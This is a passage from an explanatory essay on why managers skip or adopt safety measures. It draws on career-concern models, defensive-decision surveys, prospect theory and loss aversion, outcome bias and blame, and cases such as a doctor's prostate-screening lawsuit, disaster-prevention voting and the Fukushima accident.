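Employers may have had another reason to punish unusual choices. Funds promise investors a particular style, and investors may object if a manager abandons it. Jeff Vinik had an outstanding overall record, but he left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996, a year in which he trailed the market by six points. The press had criticised him for concentrating on technology stocks and then for moving into cash and bonds. A young manager has the same reason to invest as other managers do, whether employers dismiss those who deviate for lacking ability or for upsetting customers.

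### When a threatened manager gambles instead

A manager who expects to lose her job anyway may have reason to take more risks, because she has little left to lose and an unusual success might save her. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* models a similar incentive among fund managers. Short-term bets attract new managers because they quickly reveal whether a manager has skill, and those whose bets go badly can limit their losses by leaving. In the model, many new and unskilled managers crowd into such bets, and the researchers report that data on American funds support the model's predictions.

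The same reasoning about reputation can lead a manager to either caution or gambling. If her employer judges evidence correctly, he can't expect it to change his opinion of her on average. In the accident example, her reputation has a 2% chance of falling to 25% and a 98% chance of rising to 50.5%, which averages 50%. A choice that reveals more about her therefore spreads out her possible reputations without improving the average. She should be cautious if her present reputation is enough to keep her job, because the spread can only hurt her, and gamble if it isn't, because only a favorable surprise can save her. A losing hockey team removes its goalkeeper for the same reason.

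Chevalier and Ellison describe a model of this kind by the economist Zwiebel. Average managers in the model prefer the conventional choice because it lowers their risk of dismissal, while very strong and very weak managers may prefer an unconventional one. In another model they describe, by Prendergast and Stole, young managers are too bold because a bold choice suggests that they trust their information. But the young fund managers Chevalier and Ellison studied were more conventional than the older ones, so this motive was apparently not dominant among them.

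A good reputation might make a manager more or less willing to depart from what others do. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which well-regarded decision-makers herd less because they trust their own information more and a bad result harms them less. Earlier research had predicted a different effect. College coaches with good prospects of promotion took more risks, which fits the newer model, though they may also have wanted to attract attention.

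The safest option for a manager's career also depends on how likely each option is to look right afterwards. In *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility*, Guerrieri and Kondor modelled managers who choose between safe assets and risky bonds. When default is likely, managers without special information prefer the safe assets because these are less likely to lose them their jobs. But career concerns can either raise or lower demand for risky bonds. In the release example, accidents are so rare that skipping the check will usually look right.

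The coaches at greater risk of dismissal became more conservative, which is evidence against the idea that insecure people generally gamble. They may still have expected to keep their jobs after an ordinary season, or hoped to impress another employer if they were dismissed. The study does not show what a coach does once dismissal is nearly certain.

In football, the two motives lead to different choices, because a cautious coach kicks and a gambling coach goes for it. In the release example, both motives can lead a manager to skip the check. If skipping is customary, a manager whose job is secure may skip it to avoid standing out. For a manager who already has an 80% chance of dismissal, an accident would change the outcome only in the 20% of cases where she would otherwise have kept her job, so the check lowers her risk of dismissal by just 0.2 percentage points. If the delay adds 0.3 points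 to that risk, she is better off skipping the check.

### What managers report about themselves

Coaches and fund managers leave public records of their choices, but most managers do not, so researchers have to ask them. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"). They explained what a defensive decision was and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their ten were defensive.

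These figures could be too low or too high. They could be too low because the invitation passed down through six levels of management, and senior managers who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. Artinger and colleagues also expected people to underreport behaviour that reflects badly on them, so they considered their estimate conservative. The figures could be too high because the question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged people to report them. Managers who were frustrated with their organisation may also have been keener to reply, and some managers might have made the same decision without its defensive "component". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the survey, *Play it safe!* (2019), mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies, but gives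 no figures.

The managers' examples suggest that fear of dismissal was not the main cause. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors, and 13% involved a lack of staff or other resources. One manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague he expected to do serious harm, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it.

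People also seem to explain other people's behaviour differently from their own. When the survey asked what causes defensive decisions, 11% of respondents cited fear, mostly in colleagues. None of the examples described someone who was overly afraid. Managers may be reluctant to admit fear, or they may overestimate it in others, and a survey cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Managers whose teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of culprits reported fewer defensive decisions, with a moderate correlation of −0.31. Together, the team's response to failure, job satisfaction, willingness to speak up and the other factors measured accounted for about 13% of the variation in defensive decisions between managers.

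In *Defensive decision making* (2021), Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues examined job insecurity more directly. They asked 225 British workers how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs, and how much psychological safety their teams had, meaning the shared belief that members can take personal risks such as admitting a mistake. Six weeks later, 187 of the workers answered questions about how they made decisions. The researchers measured avoidance with statements such as "I like to leave risky decisions to others", and willingness to decide with statements such as "I make risky decisions when I feel they are right."

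Each extra point on the five-point insecurity scale was associated with 0.19 points more avoidance and 0.11 points less willingness to decide, both on seven-point scales. Each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 0.28 points less avoidance and 0.31 points more willingness. These associations are small to moderate. Because the researchers were testing several hypotheses, they had set a strict threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.007). Only the links between insecurity and avoidance and between safety and willingness met it.

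The six-week gap makes it less likely that a passing mood affected both sets of answers. But the researchers measured decision-making only in the second round, so they could not see whether it changed after people became insecure. Marx-Fleck and colleagues acknowledge that the influence might be reversed, with people who decide defensively blaming their organisations to justify their decisions.

The statements also measure something broader than defensive decisions. A junior employee who leaves a risky decision to her superiors may be doing what is best for the company. To identify a defensive decision, a researcher needs to know which option the person believed was best for the organisation and why she rejected it. The answers also don't show whether job insecurity caused the avoidance. Someone who reports high job insecurity and frequent avoidance may be protecting her job, or she may be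 a pessimist who expects the worst from her employer and from her own decisions.

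## How far does loss aversion explain skipped measures?

A manager with a secure job may still skip the check because its cost feels larger to her than its benefit. The best-known explanation for this kind of judgement is prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the situation they regard as normal, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. They are also loss averse, which means that losses weigh more with them than gains of the same size.

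### Why the reference point matters

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this idea. They wrote the value of an outcome x as

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for a loss

Here λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, which they estimated at 2.25. The exponent of 0.88 means that each additional dollar lost matters slightly less than the one before. A loss of $200 million therefore feels about 106 times as bad as a loss of $1 million, rather than 200 times.

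People in the theory also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The constant c was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With these values, small probabilities get too much weight and larger ones too little. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 4.0%, a 2% chance 6.2%, and a 50% chance 45%.

In the release example, suppose the manager regards releasing on the planned date as normal and counts any reduction in accident costs as a gain. The delay is then a loss of $1 million, and the check brings an average gain of $2 million. If she multiplies the loss by 2.25 and simply compares the result with the average gain, the delay feels like a loss of $2.25 million, so she skips the check.

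But she might instead regard a release with no delay and no accident as normal. The accident and the delay are then both losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Skipping the check has a weighted loss of 0.062 × 200^0.88, or about 6.6. Running it means losing at least $1 million for certain, with a 1% chance of losing $201 million, so the weighted loss is 0.960 × 1 + 0.040 × 201^0.88, or about 5.2. She runs the check, mainly because she overweights small probabilities. With plain probabilities, the two options would be almost equal, at 2.12 for skipping and 2.05 for running it.

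The first result is also fragile because it treats the check's benefit as a certain gain of $2 million, when the check actually offers a 1% chance of avoiding a $200 million loss. If the manager counts avoiding that loss as a gain and overweights its probability as the formula predicts, the benefit is worth 5.9 against a cost of 2.25, so she runs the check. Loss aversion therefore leads her to skip the check only if she counts avoided accidents as gains and does not overweight their small probability.

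The evidence for overweighting at such low probabilities is thin. Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts and were paid a flat fee whatever they chose. A 1% chance of losing $200 costs $2 on average, and the typical student considered it as bad as a certain loss of $3. A 1% chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the typical student considered it as bad as a certain loss of $14. The formula fits the students' choices reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the release example lies outside that range. Tversky and Kahneman cautioned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

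Insurance raises the same difficulty. Like the cost of the check, a premium is a small, certain loss that protects against a large, unlikely one. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that overweighting small probabilities may help explain why people find insurance attractive. But someone who ignores a small probability would see no benefit in paying the premium, so prospect theory alone cannot tell us whether a homeowner will insure against a rare disaster.

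The students were also more willing to gamble, rather than accept a smaller certain loss, when a loss was likely. They avoided the risk in 80% of their choices when the chance of a loss was 10% or less, but took it in 87% when the chance was 50% or more. Prospect theory therefore predicts more gambling from people who already expect to lose, such as those behind in a race, than from a manager facing a rare accident.

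### Learning about rare accidents from experience

The students read the probabilities on a screen, but a manager may have no such figures, or may trust her memory more than an analyst's estimate. If she has overseen 20 releases without the check, each with a 2% chance of an accident, the chance that she has never seen one is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Accidents seen in 20 releases | Share of managers | Accident rate in their own records |
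|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0% |
| One | 27% | 5% |
| Two or more | 6% | 10% or more |

The average rate across all these managers is correct, but two-thirds of them have seen nothing to suggest that the check is useful. The same arithmetic applies to insurance. A homeowner who faces a 1% chance of flooding each year has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a flood.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether learning from experience changes people's choices. In the study, 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of options. Half read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before choosing for real money.

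In the problem closest to a safety measure, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. It was chosen by 64% of the students who read a description of the options and 28% of those who learned about them by sampling. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students generally gave rare events too much weight after reading about them and too little after sampling.

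Part of the reason was that students sampled so little, pressing the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its probability would predict, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent results also mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs from the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare accident is unlikely to be among a manager's most recent experiences, even if she has seen one.

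Fox and Hadar question whether the students underweighted rare events at all, since many had seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* but argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation. Both explanations predict the same choice by a manager deciding whether to run the check, but they differ on what might help her. Accident records from many companies should correct her estimate if her only problem is a small sample, but better records may not be enough if she also underweights rare events that she has seen.

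Experience can also make people too cautious. After one accident in 20 releases, a manager who relies on her own record would put the risk at 5% and might pay for checks that are not worth their cost. But at any given time, managers who have seen no accidents outnumber those like her.

### Loss aversion among professional golfers

Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, used professional golf to test whether loss aversion persists despite experience, competition and high stakes. The player who takes the fewest strokes over a tournament, usually 72 holes, wins. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional often needs to finish it. Par has no effect on the prize money, but golfers may use it as a reference point, so that finishing one stroke over par feels like a loss and finishing one under, called a birdie, feels like a gain. If golfers are loss averse,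 they should try harder with a putt for par than with an equally difficult putt for a birdie.

Pope and Schweitzer analyzed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers, using laser measurements of the ball's position. Golfers were about two to four percentage points more likely to make a putt for par than a putt for birdie from the same distance. In 2,828 pairs of putts taken within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round, they made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts.

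A golfer putting for par has often already putted on that green and learned how the ball rolls there. Controlling for earlier putts reduced the gap by 20% to 30%. Golfers might also learn from the shot that brings the ball onto the green. When Pope and Schweitzer looked only at putts that followed a long approach shot and controlled for that shot's distance, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, still too large to put down to chance. The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain. It was also less than half as large in the final round as in the first, perhaps because golfers were by then comparing themselves with their rivals instead of par.

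Higher-ranked golfers were no less prone to the effect than lower-ranked ones. By Pope and Schweitzer's most conservative estimate, it added more than one stroke to a player's score per tournament. Improving by one stroke per tournament would have earned the top 20 golfers of 2007 an average of $640,000 more each that year. Some of the extra strokes may be unavoidable, because a golfer may not be able to concentrate equally hard on every putt.

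Loss aversion made the golfers more careful when they faced a possible loss. A manager who counts an accident as a loss might likewise take more care to prevent it. The golf results are therefore better evidence that an arbitrary target can influence experts than that loss aversion makes experts skip precautions. A planned release date could influence a manager the way par influences a golfer, but Pope and Schweitzer caution that their findings do not carry over directly to other fields.

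The golfers also seemed to judge each hole separately, even though only their total score mattered. Researchers call this narrow bracketing, and it can change the decision in the release example. On a single release, the check has a 1% chance of leaving the company $199 million better off and a 99% chance of leaving it $1 million worse off. If a manager takes those probabilities at face value but weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the gain counts for $1.99 million and the loss for $2.23 million, so she skips the check.

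The same manager, with the same loss aversion, would run every check if she chose one policy for 100 releases and counted only the final total. There is a 37% chance that the checks prevent no accidents and lose $100 million, which counts for about −$82 million after weighting for probability and loss aversion. The cases in which they prevent at least one accident contribute about $137 million, which outweighs that loss.

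### Harm through action and inaction

People may also judge a harm differently depending on whether they caused it or allowed it. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm through inaction to equal or smaller harm through action. They asked 53 students to imagine a disease that would kill ten in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate they thought the government should accept in a compulsory programme.

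Someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept up to nine deaths in 10,000. Only 9% of the students answered nine or ten, while 57% chose a number between one and eight, and 23% would accept none. Some students may have objected to compulsion, but when Ritov and Baron specified that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, 47% accepted the maximum risk, even though the programme was still compulsory. The students were apparently reluctant to cause the death of a child who would otherwise have lived.

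In a later experiment, participants were more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that certain children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although no available test could identify those children and the overall risk was unchanged. Ritov and Baron suggest that people delay acting when they notice that information is missing, even if they cannot get it.

Omission bias is related to loss aversion because people may treat harm from inaction as a missed gain and harm from action as a loss. Ritov and Baron thought loss aversion played only a small part in the bias. Many participants argued that failing to act does not cause the harm that follows.

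In the release example, omission bias matters more if the check could itself lead to harm. Suppose the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, and delaying the release for the check adds a 0.3% chance of a separate accident that also costs $200 million. The expected total cost of running the check is then $3.6 million, still less than the $4 million cost of skipping it. But omission bias would encourage the manager to release the model without the check, because if the flaw caused an accident during the delay, she would have brought it about by ordering the check.

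Omission bias could also favour caution. If nothing is released until the manager signs a form, signing is the action and not signing is the omission. The bias is more than a preference for keeping things as they are. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron found that people preferred inaction even when it would bring about a change.

Omission bias may be weaker among managers than among students imagining a vaccine. Ritov and Baron report that most participants in studies of omission bias don't show it, and that people in positions of responsibility can be biased towards action instead. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), participants who did not know the result of a decision about a production process thought it better to change the process than to leave it alone. They reversed their judgement when they learned that leaving it alone would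 have turned out even better. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination research has identified either a true omission or a bias. Omission bias may therefore influence safety decisions, but it would be risky to assume that most managers have it.

### How general is loss aversion?

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not support the general principle that losses matter more than gains. Gal began to doubt this when he ran a version of a well-known experiment in which people who own a mug value it more than people who do not. He got the usual result, but his participants hardly seemed to care about the mugs, and he suspected that they held on to what they had mostly out of inertia (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, Undark, 2021).

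A manager might also skip the check out of inertia, because releasing on schedule requires no new decision. A company could test this by making the check automatic unless she cancels it, while keeping its cost and benefit the same. If she then leaves the check in place, inertia is a plausible explanation. The test would not be conclusive, because the new schedule might also become her reference point, and cancelling the check would then feel like losing some safety.

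The way researchers measure loss aversion can affect how much of it they find. Ert and Erev (2013) found in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* that people more often follow simple rules such as "choose the option with the best worst outcome" when doing so costs them little. Such choices look like loss aversion, but people may stop making them when caution becomes expensive.

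Across many studies, however, the average participant gives more weight to losses than to gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). Earlier reviews found lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists estimates of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial gambles, and 1.49 and 1.73 from 33 studies of consumers choosing between brands.

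Average loss aversion can also hide large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed representative samples totaling about 3,000 Americans and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Although the gamble loses money on average, 60% of a representative sample accepted it, compared with 28% of a sample of undergraduates. Economists had predicted the students' choices well but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

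The public's choices did not reflect a general love of gambling. When no loss was possible, only 39% preferred an even chance of winning $15 to a certain $5.90. Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overlooked loss tolerance mainly because they relied on students. Some of those studies also never offered a gamble that loses money on average, which made strong loss tolerance hard to detect.

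These findings do not imply that half of managers are loss tolerant, because loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, and managers may resemble the students more than they resemble the general public. But the gambles involved a few dollars of the participants' own money, while a manager deciding on the check risks $1 million of her company's money. Her career concerns may affect her decision more than her feelings about the company's losses.

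The dispute weakens the claim that nearly everyone gives losses about twice as much weight as gains, but not the broader idea that people often judge outcomes from a reference point and treat gains and losses differently. In the release example, a manager who compares a $1 million loss with a $2 million gain will skip the check only if her loss-aversion coefficient is above 2. At the original estimate of 2.25, she would skip it. Brown and colleagues' average is slightly below 2, although their interval includes 2. With a coefficient of 1.31, she would run the check unless the delay cost more than about $1.5 million.

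Even when a manager counts avoided accidents as gains, loss aversion of ordinary strength can explain only skipped measures whose benefits are less than about twice their cost. It cannot explain why a company would skip a measure worth five times its cost. It is also too weak to explain why football coaches punted when they needed one yard, since Romer's estimate for them implies a loss-aversion coefficient of about three. Some people are that loss averse, but the average participant in these studies is not.

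## How do visibility and blame decide which measures are taken?

Other people will judge a manager's decision about a check, however she feels about its cost. They can see that a release was late or that an accident happened, but they seldom see the odds she was given.

### Judging a decision by its result

To test for outcome bias, Baron and Hershey gave participants all the information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome was no further evidence of the quality of the choice. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both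 versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count when rating a decision. Seven said no, but still gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but the results had influenced all four.

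Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. The gap is larger than in the original study, perhaps because nobody could compare the two versions, or because the researchers used only one of the 15 original cases. Participants also differed from those in the original study in what they thought was fair. Only 44 said that results should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher. Most of the others may have judged by results because they had thought about it and believed it was right.

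Participants who read that the patient had died were also slightly less likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation. A failed choice therefore looks more unusual than it was, which puts anyone who departs from custom at a disadvantage.

Some related findings are weaker. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated an experiment on how results affect judgements of ethics and did not confirm the original result. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which senior doctors showed less outcome bias, so a manager's superiors may be fairer judges than students.

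In the release example, a superior who read the manager's records would criticise her every time she skipped the check. A superior who looked only at results would criticise her after 2% of unchecked releases and 1% of checked ones, so the check would lower her risk of criticism by only one percentage point. To give her the same reason to run it, the second superior's penalty for an accident would have to be 100 times as severe as the first superior's penalty for a skipped check.

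### Sued for following the guidelines

In *Winners and Losers* (Merenstein, 2004), the American doctor Daniel Merenstein describes what can happen when a sound but less common choice is followed by a bad result. In July 1999, while still in training, he examined a 53-year-old man, explained the risks and benefits of a blood test for prostate cancer, and noted the conversation in the man's chart. Nearly all the national guidelines advised doctors to discuss the test and decide with the patient, because it can raise false alarms and find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The man did not have the test. Another doctor later ordered it without any discussion, and the man turned out to have an incurable cancer.

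At the trial in 2003, the patient said the conversation had never taken place. His lawyer also argued that Merenstein should have skipped the conversation and ordered the test. Four doctors testified that they did this with men over 50, and Merenstein thought that more than half of doctors probably did the same. The law compared him with ordinary practice, so following the guidelines protected him less than following custom would have. The jury cleared him but found his training programme liable for $1 million.

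Merenstein saw the verdict as a rejection of evidence-based medicine. But he was a defendant describing his own case, and the jurors may have believed the patient's account of the conversation. There was also no good evidence that an earlier test would have changed the outcome, so the case shows how readily jurors can blame a decision for a bad result even when nobody can show that the decision caused it.

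Ordering the test would have been much safer for Merenstein, even if it had led to surgery for a harmless cancer, because the patient might well have thanked him for saving his life. In the year before the trial, he began to protect himself, as a manager does by following the herd. He stopped discussing the risks and benefits of screening, ordered more tests and referred more patients to other doctors.

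### Relief, prevention and votes

Politicians face a similar choice between preventing disasters and helping victims afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national changes between elections, so the results depend on how spending and votes changed within each county.

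When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness spending appeared to save far more than it cost. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage over the next election cycle, a saving of about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra then assumed that the interest rate was 4% and that the protection would lose 6% of its value each year, which gave a total return of about $15 per dollar spent.

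The saving in the first cycle is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent projects first, the next one on the list would return less.

The reason voters ignored preparedness is less clear. They may not have noticed it, or they may have been unable to tell how much worse a flood would have been without it. But larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which is some evidence that voters didn't simply overlook them. Voters also rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, which people could hardly have missed. Receiving money may have mattered more to them than whether the government acted before or after the disaster.

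*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. Healy and Malhotra had studied votes but had not asked people their opinions. In the newer surveys, 69% of Americans preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Survey respondents do not have to pay the taxes they support, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. A separate experiment, *Prevention or relief?* (2026), likewise found no general preference for relief.

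Both sets of findings can be true, because voters read about prevention on a ballot measure but may never hear that a president has paid for a stronger levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it. However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which state legislators typically thought that the public cared more about relief. Officials may therefore neglect prevention because they underestimate how much voters care about it.

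Voters can also have good reason to hesitate when a leader stands to gain from a safety measure. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research on how people lose trust in leaders who could personally benefit from the policies they support. If voters can't see whether a levee is needed, they may ask whether the leaders who support it would profit from it.

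Criticism has also influenced officials directly. Healy and Malhotra interviewed staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who attributed the growing emphasis on relief partly to complaints about how the government had treated victims of a major earthquake and a hurricane.

### Too much caution or too little

These cases suggest a rule. Suppose a manager cares only about blame, and people blame her in proportion to the losses they can trace to her. She will take a safety measure if

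d × C < a × R

Suppose a decision-maker counts only the costs and accident losses that people trace to her. If people trace the same share of each to her, she makes the right choice, which is to take a safety measure when it lowers the expected accident loss by more than it costs. If they trace accidents to her more easily than the delays a measure causes, she will be too cautious, and if they trace delays more easily, she will not be cautious enough.

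In the release example, R is $2 million, and everyone knows who ordered the delay, so d is 100%. If people trace only 40% of an accident's cost to the decision-maker, the check is worth $800,000 to her, and she will not accept a delay that costs $1 million. The table gives the highest delay cost she would accept for the same check.

| | People trace all of the delay's cost to her | People trace a tenth of the delay's cost to her |
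|---|---|---|
| They trace all of the accident's cost to her | $2 million (the right amount) | $20 million (too cautious) |
| They trace 40% of the accident's cost to her | $800,000 (not cautious enough) | $8 million (too cautious) |

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argue that its officials have a motive to ask for too many tests, because they are easier to blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. If they approve a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims can be identified, and reporters can find out who signed the approval. If they spend another year testing a drug that works, some patients die who would have lived, but those patients appear to have died of their illness, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The argument doesn't establish that approval is too slow in practice, because the same tests also keep dangerous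 drugs off the market.

A manager who skips a safety check is less likely to be blamed for a resulting accident, because it may happen years later, after she has changed jobs, and may have several causes.

Rare and very large accidents also lower a, even if everyone knows who was responsible. An employer can dismiss a manager only once. If the employer would already dismiss her over a $20 million loss, a $200 million accident is no worse for her career, so she feels only a tenth of the loss. The check is then worth $200,000 to her.

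Baron and Hershey tested how much people's ratings of a decision depend on the result of the rejected option when they know that result. In one experiment, a man took $200 instead of an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he would have won. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option changed ratings by about half as much as the result of the chosen one. People do hold a missed opportunity against a decision-maker, but only if they learn of it, and nobody can identify which accident a safety check prevented.

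### Measures adopted for show

People may also reward a decision-maker for appearing careful. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of having cancer. She and her doctor have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Of every 1,000 women like her, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive, so a positive result would raise her chance to only 17%. The X-ray cannot change the treatment, and it has costs and risks, so the doctor should not order it.

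In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, 29 participants rated a doctor who ordered this useless test at 13.4 if the patient had cancer and 18.7 if she did not. A doctor who correctly skipped it got −11.0 and −10.5 in the same two cases. Participants also rated the first doctor's competence at about 76 out of 100 and the second's at about 47. Ordering the test affected the ratings much more than the outcome did. Baron and Hershey designed these cases to study the effect of outcomes, and many participants probably never worked out that the test was useless, but superiors and customers don't usually do the arithmetic either.

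A manager who understands this may prefer a visible measure to an effective one. Suppose she can afford either the check, which outsiders never hear about, or a public certificate that lowers the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.9%. If an accident happens, the certificate will halve the blame she receives because she can show that she took precautions.

| | Chance of an accident | Blame if it happens | Expected blame |
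|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden check | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| Public certificate | 1.9% | 50 | 0.95 |

She chooses the certificate, although it gives only a tenth of the protection. Visibility can help a measure work, as when a thief sees a guard at a door and stays away. The problem arises when the people who assign blame can see a measure but cannot tell how well it works.

### When a precaution looks like an admission

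A new precaution can also draw attention to the years when it was missing, and that omission looks worse the better the precaution works. If a plant needs a higher sea wall now, people will ask why it was running without one last year.

In the release example, suppose the company has already sold several models without the check. Introducing it now carries a 5% chance that customers will demand a recall costing $40 million. This raises the check's expected cost from $1 million to $3 million, which is more than its $2 million benefit. Each unchecked release gives the company more to explain, so the check becomes harder to introduce. The recall might be good for everyone else if the older models are unsafe.

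American courts reduce this problem by generally not letting victims use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent. The rule does not protect owners from regulators, neighbours or the press.

Japan's worst nuclear accident, at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, may be an example. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences. Managers asked outside experts for further study and did not build new protection.

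Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. After interviewing 1,167 people, the commission called the accident "clearly 'man-made'", as reported in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). It found that regulators and managers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had deliberately postponed decisions despite several opportunities to act. According to NAIIC, TEPCO expected new safety rules to interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to introduce rules that suggested otherwise.

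TEPCO maintained that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, and it treated the 2008 estimate as a trial calculation without a firm scientific basis. The *Wrap-up and Recommendations* of the government's Investigation Committee named the earthquake and tsunami as the accident's direct causes, but found that failures of prevention and emergency planning had helped make it so serious.

The parliamentary commission also suggested that the earthquake might have burst pipes in reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, according to a summary by Copeland Borough Council (2012), the local authority for the area around England's Sellafield nuclear site. TEPCO blamed the tsunami. If the commission was right about the pipes, tsunami protection might not have saved that reactor.

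The commission's members knew the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The 2008 estimate is less open to this objection because engineers made it before the accident. A fair judgement would still require knowing how many equally alarming estimates other plants had set aside without a disaster. The evidence about motives is weaker still. Fear of lawsuits and public alarm could explain the delay, but so could reluctance to spend money on an event that managers thought unlikely.

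### What Merenstein's colleagues did next

The rule predicts that, after the verdict, doctors at the practice where Merenstein had trained would order the test without discussing it first. They knew that an untested patient could cost them $1 million, while a patient who was tested needlessly would probably never complain.

Researchers happened to be studying discussions of prostate cancer screening at the practice already. In *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit*, Krist, Woolf and Johnson (2007) compared questionnaires from 180 patients who visited before the whole practice knew of the case with those from 165 who visited after Merenstein's article appeared. The share of patients who reported having substantial control over the decision was 91% before and 90% afterwards. The doctors also covered about as many topics as before and spent about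 as long on them.

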